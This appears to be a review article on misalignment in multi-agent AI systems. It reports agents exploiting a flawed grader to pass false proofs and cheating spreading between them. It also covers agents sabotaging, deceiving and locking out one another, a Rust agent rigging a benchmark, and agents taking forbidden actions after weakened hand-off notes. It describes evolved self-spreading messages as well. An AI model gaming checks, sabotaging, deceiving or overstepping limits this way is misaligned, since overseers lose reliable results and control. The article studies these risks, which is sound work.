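In Vaid's task, honest code could never pass, so all the accepted work was cheating. His rates therefore describe agents that cannot complete their task within the rules. Cheating should spread less when agents can pass honestly.

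An agent can also spread cheating through advice. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied cheats from example programs, but it cheated on 16% to 41% of problems when one of the trained agents wrote its plan, depending on how much feedback the two received. Cheating can also help an agent get selected for tasks. Several models that assigned tasks chose the cheating agent more often than a non-cheating version of it, because they could see its record of passed tests.

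### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

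The gap between 44% and 2% suggests that cheating spreads from neighbour to neighbour, but other causes may contribute to it. Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not assign which neighbours cheated, and a problem that invites cheating would produce both more cheating agents and more cheating neighbours. Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In a separate test, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

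The rule-breaking stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheats labelled as accepted did carry over to new problems within one conversation, but hardly at all through written notes. The cheats in the networks had no such labels, which may be why they did not carry over. The second problem may also have been harder to cheat on.

### The Google DeepMind research swarm

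Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, but Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw one arise unprompted in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). According to Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 472*, they set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The instructions forbade cheating and said that any attempt to get round the checks would be rejected. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, where the system automatically published every accepted proof.

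The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader that let invalid proofs pass. Its accepted work went into the library, where other agents studied it and worked out how to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

- 9% used the flaw without hesitation.
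- 5% refused at first and later used it.
- 24% refused and objected.
- 62% never noticed it.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 (37%) cheated. This is far below the rates for OpenAI models in Vaid's experiments, although many problems here could be solved honestly.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent that changed its mind after seeing others cheat without consequence and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The payoffs also encouraged cheating. The first accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so an agent that kept working honestly could lose the problem to one that cheated with a fraction of the effort. As with the apples in Gathering, taking a problem first left less for everyone else.

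The agents that objected sent private warnings, posted on the message board, filed bug reports, proposed repairs and staged a boycott. One tested the flaw, declined to use it, warned the others and left. None of this stopped the cheating from spreading. The agents could not remove a false proof, dispute a claim or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their complaints during the run.

The case shows that cheating can start without researchers planting it and then spread among agents doing demanding work. It is weaker evidence about the cause than Vaid's experiments, because the library, the acceptance of false proofs, the race for problems and the idle complaints channel were all present together, and the researchers did not remove them one at a time. The agents' stated reasons don't settle the question either. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes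 a freak result unlikely but doesn't show which parts of the set-up caused it.

### What slows the spread

Vaid's experiments allow a direct comparison of several measures, all tested on gpt-5.6-luna.

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One honest agent's warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
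| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |

The warnings, which named the faulty test and the rule, worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. This fits the DeepMind case, where the first objections came after the grader had accepted false proofs. The audit line helped, but it also said that the cheater had been penalised, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reversing the acceptance from the effect of the punishment.

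Rejecting a cheat does not reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

Review does more to keep cheats out of the finished product. Hu and colleagues found that every model they tested cheated less when asked to check its own code, but most still cheated sometimes. A separate reviewing agent reduced cheating further, in several cases almost to zero, but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when shown that the code had passed the flawed check, so an acceptance label can mislead reviewers as well as workers.

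Some kinds of contagion are much easier to contain. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that urge an agent to adopt a belief or take an action and then pass the message on. They used a language model to refine the messages over many generations, keeping those that spread best. In one test, agents met in pairs and lost access to their conversation afterwards, so a message could survive only if an agent saved it to a file.

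Many messages spread well, but adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, even against messages refined to defeat the warning. The warned agent often persuaded the other agent to delete the message. On a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted the message, ordinary messages failed to spread.

A prohibition in the instructions protected Vaid's and DeepMind's agents much less than a warning protected the agents in *Mind Viruses*. One likely reason is that a self-spreading message distracts an agent from its task, whereas a cheat appears to complete it. The warning also described the threat, so the agents could recognise it.

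Repeating an agent's instructions can backfire. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had models answer personality questions before and after playing three-player social dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism rose by 36 percentage points when one opponent had malicious instructions and the other had benevolent ones. When all three players had the same neutral instructions, it rose by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Qwen2.5 72B's score fell in both settings.

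When the researchers repeated Llama's instructions at every turn, its score rose by 45 points. When they also reminded it of attitudes it had endorsed before the game, its score rose by only 4. The repeated instructions described the model as a competitive player, which may explain why they made matters worse. The scores come from questionnaire answers, so they are weaker evidence of rule-breaking than the coding experiments.

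### Which models resist?

The studies disagree about which models are most vulnerable. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 resisted, while every OpenAI model tested became more likely to cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, cheated in 85% of its programs after reading ten examples, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 appeared resistant partly because the test stopped early. When its first program failed and it received the error report, it then cheated about 25% of the time. Opus 4.7's cheating rate fell to 19% when the cheat in the examples looked out of place in the program rather than resembling ordinary supporting code. A model can also have a low rate because it lacks the skill to reproduce a cheat, but that cannot explain Opus 5.5's result, since it identified the fault every time.

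The same model can resist one kind of influence from other agents and give in to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the more natural-looking cheat in 69% to 77% of its programs, and it was the model used in DeepMind's swarm. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that it strongly resisted messages telling it to perform an action and pass the instruction on, because it treated self-replication as unsafe in itself. GPT-5.4 rejected their message calling for AI supremacy but accepted many of the messages that asked for an action. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.4 also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

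## How do the number of agents and the mix of models change the outcome?

The size of a group and its mix of models can change what it does, even when the task and each model's weights stay the same. Google DeepMind's swarm had 100 agents, all running one model, so it cannot show how ten agents would have behaved, or 100 agents running several models.

### A game in which agents agree on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies group size with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. Software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers both words and the points from its last five encounters. The instructions don't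 mention a wider population, so any agreement across the group has to come from pairs trying to match.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". In the game, the words are only labels, so either word in a pair would work equally well.

Running a model for every choice would be too expensive in a large population, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then simulated agents from these tables. This was feasible because an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. Checks with live models in small populations gave similar results. Population sizes ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London.

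Individual bias in this game is an agent's preference before its first encounter. Collective bias is the tendency of whole populations to settle on one of the words. Flint and colleagues found that interaction could change the first into the second in three ways:

- **Amplification** strengthens a preference that the agents already have. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of 24 settled on it more often than that leaning alone would suggest.
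- **Induction** creates a preference among neutral agents. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups settled on "African" more often.
- **Reversal** overturns a preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models treated the two words almost identically.

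Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the results were:

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a test with ten agents, groups would therefore settle on "White" 28% of the time, although groups of 1,000 never did. A test with five Llama agents would not show the reversal. No single size is large enough for every test, because the outcome became certain with two agents for one combination of model and words, and with about 10,000 for another.

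Adding agents does not always lead to agreement, however. Large populations of Llama agents often failed to settle on either "old" or "young". Flint and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents that could see the whole population failed to reach agreement once it exceeded a certain size.

### Why chance matters more in small groups

A simpler, invented game shows how size can have this effect. In each round, every agent sees three choices from the previous round, picked at random. It chooses word A if at least two of them were A, and word B if none was. If exactly one was A, it still chooses A 20% of the time. When a share p of a very large population chose A in the last round, the share in the next round is

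p_next = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + 0.2 × 3p(1 − p)²

The terms cover agents that saw three, two and one A. The share stays constant if it starts at 0, 2/7 (about 29%) or 1. It rises to 1 if it starts above 2/7 and falls to 0 if it starts below. These two ranges of starting points are called the basins of attraction of the two outcomes.

A large population ends up on A if its agents begin with no preference, and even if they begin by choosing A only 40% of the time. The same rule can therefore create a collective preference where the agents had none (induction) or overturn the one they started with (reversal), because an agent's first choice does not predict how it will respond to a mixed record.

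In a group of ten neutral agents, however, two or fewer choose A in the first round about 5% of the time, which puts the group in B's basin. Chance can also push a small group across the boundary in later rounds. With 1,000 neutral agents, the share choosing A in the first round is almost always between 45% and 55%, so A wins nearly every time. Similarly, in the naming game, a few early matches can fill most of a small group's memories before the model's usual response to mixed memories has much effect.

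### The equation for a very large population

Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field model of the full game. In this model, x_k is the share of agents with memory k, for each possible memory, and q(i) is the probability that an agent with memory i chooses the first word.

The probability that a random encounter pairs a first agent holding memory i with a second holding memory j is x_i x_j. Both agents choose the first word with probability q(i)q(j), and both choose the second with probability (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)). The two possible mismatches have probabilities q(i)(1 − q(j)) and (1 − q(i))q(j). The first agent then adds the encounter to its memory, dropping the oldest one if the memory is full. P_k(i, j) is the probability that its new memory is k.

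If each agent has one encounter per unit of time on average, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term subtracts agents with memory k as they enter an encounter. The double sum adds every agent that leaves an encounter with memory k, including those that entered with it.

At a fixed point, these gains and losses balance for every memory. Complete agreement is a fixed point if an agent that remembers five matches on a word always chooses that word again. To find out whether the agreement would survive a small disturbance, the researchers gave a tiny share of agents, ε_i, some other memory i. If n is the memory that everyone else shares, the disturbance changes according to

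dε_k/dt = −ε_k + 2 Σ_i ε_i T_k(i, n)

T_k(i, n) is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a pair with memories i and n ends up with memory k. The factor of 2 appears because an unusual agent changes its partner's memory as well as its own. Solutions vary as e^(λt), so the disturbance grows if the largest λ is positive. If the largest λ is negative, the disturbance dies out and the agreement is stable.

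An earlier version of the paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), lists these values. For GPT-4o, λ is −0.616 at agreement on "White" and −0.918 at agreement on "African". Both are stable, and large groups settle on "African" because they start in its basin of attraction. For Llama, agreement on "straight" is unstable (0.255) and agreement on "gay" is stable (−0.060). When Llama chooses between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, which explains why large populations stay mixed.

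Flint and colleagues point out that the bias they measure is a gap within the game between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values. Each population used a single model, and any agent could meet any other. The effect of population size persisted when agents gave short reasons for their choices, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversal does too.

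There is some evidence that group size matters in practical work. When Anthropic increased a group building a computer game from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the shared project. The share fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

### Conformity and shared bias

The naming game rewards agents for matching. De Marzo and colleagues offered no such reward, but majorities still influenced their agents. One formula fitted nearly all the combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions:

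P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 when no agent holds it to 1 when all agents do, and P(m) is the chance that an agent chooses it. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A larger β means agents follow the majority more closely, and h is their bias towards the first opinion.

The group's balance of opinion stops changing, on average, when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1, a group can remain on the side that its members are biased against, as long as the size of the bias is below

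h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. With a bias of 0.2, an agent that saw an even split would choose the first opinion 69% of the time. But if almost everyone in a large group started with the second opinion, the group could stay at about 94% in favour of it.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit on 20 opinion pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The limit correctly identified the pairs for which groups recovered and those for which they remained on that side. More than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B were in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 30% for GPT-5-mini. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 agents with fixed opinions could not permanently shift a group of 50.

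The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned" because it holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even start. Their opinion pairs included tea and coffee, so the 60% does not measure how often groups reached harmful outcomes. The agents saw only a list of opinions, without arguments or evidence, which may have given the majority more influence than it would have in ordinary work.

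Agents can also agree without influencing one another much. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small model on a grid. Each copy saw whether its four neighbours had chosen "yes" or "no", and then made its own choice. De Nobili separated the two influences with the formula

ln(chance of "yes" / chance of "no") = 2(h + Jk)

where k is the number of neighbours on "yes" minus the number on "no", J measures their influence and h is again bias, on a different scale. For Llama 3.1 8B at the least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. Even with all four neighbours on "no", the formula gives a 94% chance of "yes".

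Bias was much stronger than conformity in all three models De Nobili tested. De Nobili concludes that agreement among copies of such a model is no stronger evidence than one agent repeating its answer. This fits De Marzo and colleagues' finding that groups of the same Llama model returned to their own leaning. However, De Nobili's agents had no real question to answer, so the bias may have been little more than a preference for the word "yes".

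Models differ widely in how readily they yield to their peers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that yielded ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. For comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a rate of about 32% for people facing a unanimous wrong majority in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments.

Showing an agent answers from more peers may have little effect. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five, and that models rarely adopted an answer far from their own. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which conformity increased with the number of peers who agreed.

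Agents that agree early can also fail to use what each of them knows. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

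### When identical agents make the same choice

Copies of a model can act alike before they have seen one another's work. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

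A mistake repeated across agents can do harm. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of making a certain error. If their errors are independent, all ten will make it about once in 10 trillion attempts. If they always make the same choice, all ten will make it once in 20 attempts. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the average would not detect the difference.

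In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes this failure to the agents' similar behaviour. But the queue was also a social dilemma, since an agent that asks more often may get its jobs in ahead of the others. A more varied group might have flooded it too, and Anthropic does not describe a comparison with one. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and models, but still to resemble one another more than people do. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using a resource.

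### Emergence World

Using several models should make identical choices less common, but it also exposes each agent to behaviour it would not meet among copies of itself. In the pricing experiments, the effect of mixing models depended on which models competed. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied mixtures of models in a simulated town over 15 days.

Five towns each had ten agents, with the same set of roles in every town. The agents could talk, trade, publish and vote on new laws, and they died if they ran out of energy. They could also punch one another, steal or set buildings on fire, although the rules prohibited all three. Four towns each ran on a single model. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

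| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and call the resulting change "normative drift". For example, Claude broke no rules in its own town but committed three violations in 8,168 actions in the mixed one.

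All three violations counted in the study came from one agent, Kade, and were against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The study defines violations as only punches, thefts and arson, so the threat should not have been counted.

Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If it had been breaking rules there at the same rate as in the mixed town, and each action were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of seeing none. The other nine Claude agents also committed none, so the model's clean record there is less likely to be chance. But nobody in that town was burning down houses, so the comparison can't show whether Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms in the mixed town or would have retaliated against an arsonist in any town.

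Grok's rate fell by about 90%, much more than Claude's. Calmer neighbours may have restrained the Grok agents, but the Grok agents also had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town. The Grok town's rate also covers a much shorter period, because every agent there had died within four days.

Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depended on the model rather than the role. They point out that the risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. However, the Claude figure comes from the mixed town and the Grok figure from the all-Grok town, so the agent's neighbours differed too. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so the model alone cannot explain their behaviour.

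The choice of measure also affects which town looks safest. The Claude town had no violent crime, theft or arson, but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents asked others for money while falsely claiming to have none.

The researchers ran each set-up several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent, but their figures come from one run per town. They warn against treating the results as a ranking of models or as proof of cause. *Fortune* nevertheless ranked the models in the headline of its report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026).

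Thousands of logged actions do not make up for the small number of runs, because the agents in a town react to one another. One early fire can affect everything that follows, so each town is closer to a single observation than to thousands. To separate the effects of model, role and neighbours, researchers would need to run many mixed towns, randomly assigning models to roles each time.

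## How do roles, hierarchy and conflicting assignments change what agents do?

Emergence World compared towns that ran on different models. Shen and colleagues kept the model the same and changed how the agents were organised. They gave each task to a single agent, and then to a team of agents with different jobs and a common goal.

### One agent or a whole consultancy

Ten of the twelve tasks were client requests to a consultancy, based on conduct for which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It notes that its most profitable customers often include low-income households and minority communities, who refinance or pay late fees. A team of managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails about each request, and a communications director wrote the proposal. In the other two tasks, teams of programmers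 built a system that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

Seven language models scored each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics scale came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The researchers measured the software's results directly. They compared article views with the share of misinformation, and cost per patient with the share of sepsis cases missed. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

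With Claude Opus 4.1, consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. On the software tasks, the differences were in the same directions but were only 0.09 to 0.16. The consultancy scores may exaggerate the trade-off, because any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one lost points on the business scale. The software scores are better evidence that the trade-off is real, because they did not depend on a judge's opinion.

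Single agents also refused more often, and refusals scored close to full marks for ethics. To test whether this explained the ethics gap, Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. The gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original 1-to-7 scale, so refusals accounted for about 22% of it.

People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. Without the refusals, single agents still averaged 0.70. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists. Their ratings agreed moderately well with the models' scores (rank correlation 0.57).

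### A proposal that no agent owns

After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues concluded that dividing up the work narrows what each agent considers. When a manager hands out smaller tasks, an ethical constraint tends to disappear unless the manager writes it into them. Agents with broad jobs raised concerns, while agents working on financial projections or web searches just contributed their part. Each specialist improved a piece of the proposal, but none took responsibility for the whole. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders.

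In the bank example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested another way to make money, but a team proposed focusing on postcodes with low household incomes. The team's members had ethical concerns, but these led only to a plan to document business reasons for the strategy in case regulators objected.

In one run of the news task, an agent wrote that the system should limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. That ranking would make sense for a list of articles to fact-check, so the agents may have misunderstood each other rather than chosen article views over accuracy. A low ethics score can therefore reflect poor coordination.

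How a team was organised mattered much less than whether a team or a single agent did the work. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying their hierarchy, mix of jobs and email contacts, and found only small effects on the scores. They also report that simple review steps did not close the gap between teams and single agents. Their explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself, because it rests mainly on their reading of the transcripts.

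### What agents lose when they hand over work

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how constraints disappear. In each task, an unmet condition ruled out an action. For example, nobody could send a document until the security team had approved it. One agent correctly identified the obstacle, another wrote a hand-off note, and a third chose an action using the note but not the full policy.

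When the note stated the obstacle in full, the third agent never took the forbidden action. When the note put off responsibility for resolving the obstacle, 76.7% of notes made it seem less binding, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. Repeated summarising weakened the obstacle in more notes (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%). A note that weakened the obstacle could still mention the missing approval but call it a formality.

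The researchers then tried two fixes on a set of mostly damaged notes. Restoring the full description reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the third agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6% but left the notes unchanged. A test that measured only the final action would miss the damaged notes, and another agent might later act on one without checking.

These rates show how much harm a weakened note can do, but not how often working teams write one. Sun and colleagues chose how the notes changed, and their basic instructions told the third agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. They also simulated the repeated summaries within a single response instead of passing them along a real chain of agents.

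Hand-offs can also lose things that agents have worked out for themselves. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six models on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept the full record. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. By the end, the eight agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four games.

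Most of the chain's loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Replacing the agent did not cause the loss, because a chain did as well as a single agent if each newcomer received the full record. The 300-character limit on notes caused only a small part of it. When the writers could read the records of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. A clue that means little in the second game may explain the fifth, but by then the chain has discarded it.

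*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a chain of three agents that turned a technical report into an advertisement. Another model scored how far the advertisement differed from the report, and the average scores for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33 out of 10. Most errors were omissions or exaggerations. However, the study did not test one agent writing the advertisement directly from the report, so the exaggeration may have come from the task rather than the hand-offs between agents.

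In another of their tests, GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request while working alone. It never asked when it was the first agent in a travel-booking or trading pipeline, although each version ran only three times. Giving every agent the original request also has a drawback. Agents writing a market report duplicated more of one another's work when they could see the client's request as well as their own assignments.

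### Incompatible assignments

The agents in these chains had compatible jobs. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model assignments that could not all succeed. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared machine, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

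With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. A run could end with one agent shutting the others out, with all but one giving up, or with a truce.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. In many truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce, so the high truce rate does not reflect some serious misconduct.

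Even when agents reached a truce, they did not always do what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to choose the language by testing which version ran fastest. One agent, assigned Rust, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their assignments. Anthropic describes no comparison in which the assignments were compatible, so it is unclear how much of the hostility came from the conflicting assignments and how much from finding unknown agents on the same machine.

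Agents with the same assignment can also come into conflict when resources are scarce. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents needed a total of 30 hours of computing, but only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to help each other while the third could not finish. Charging $80 for the move made these alliances shorter and the failures less common. Huang and colleagues describe only six runs, so the result is suggestive at best.

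A mediator may help when agents have conflicting requirements. In another experiment by the same researchers, three agents with different cultural rules planned a festival. When a fourth agent only listed their disagreements, one of three runs reached the researchers' threshold for agreement, and it did not do so consistently. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three runs reached the threshold. But the fourth agent also scored the level of agreement, so it was judging the success of its own proposals.

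### When job titles matter

Anthropic told some of its game-building groups to form teams and specified the teams for others, such as programming, art and testing. In the remaining groups, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that these instructions made little difference. But all the games were bad, so comparing their quality couldn't reveal a modest benefit from better organisation.

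Which model the agents ran on made a clearer difference. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes over 12 hours and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes into the shared project, largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high success rate with substantial work on shared files. Some developers train agents specifically to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others.

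An agent's title can have a large effect on other agents when it indicates whom to believe. Huang and colleagues had five agents choose a medical treatment in sequence. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced, while warning them that authorities can be wrong, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs.

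Models also differ in how closely they keep to a role. In a simulated warehouse, one agent fetched items and a faster one packed them. The packer lost points whenever it had nothing to pack. It started fetching items itself in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with GPT-4o-mini. No instruction forbade the packer from fetching, so it may have been showing useful initiative rather than disobeying.

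### Linked groups and the loss of variety

A group can also produce less varied ideas than you would expect from its size. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal. For each type of group, they ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics. They calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains.

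Groups of junior researchers working as equals scored 8.08 for variety of ideas, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model that judged the proposals rated the experts' slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Groups led by a senior expert also produced similar ideas. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior agents produced more varied ideas than junior ones when they worked as equals. But proposals from groups without any assigned roles clustered about as tightly as those from leader-led groups, so having a leader cannot fully explain the similarity.

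Going from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score, a measure of how varied the ideas were, only from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the score per agent fell by more than half. Groups started with more varied ideas when members wrote their own before seeing anyone else's. Splitting a group into smaller ones kept its members criticising one another for longer.

Separate groups kept arriving at similar proposals, even though the ideas within a single discussion became somewhat more varied as the agents refined them. Someone who watched only one discussion could easily miss the overall loss of variety.

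Groups can lose information as well as ideas. In Anthropic's experiment with private facts, groups running most Claude models did worse than a coin toss. The experiment follows a social psychology design called a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that comparing the group with a single agent that has all the facts shows whether poor discussion or poor reasoning caused the failure. Anthropic's single agents rarely failed, so the groups failed because they did not share or use what their members knew.

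Telling agents to trust one another more would be a risky remedy. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Agents need to discount an unreliable source in this test, but still take a lone dissenter seriously in the first.

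Letting agents communicate can also widen their search. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for software flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned area. The linked agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups. About half of the flaws the linked agents found were outside the assigned areas, and within those areas both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The linked agents' main advantage may therefore have been their freedom to choose where to look.

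### When a newer model behaves differently

Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents running the same model.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
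| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With the newer model, the gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in two settings. In the news task, both recommended less misinformation than before, but the difference between them stayed the same. Improving a model can therefore make a team safer without making it as safe as a single agent.

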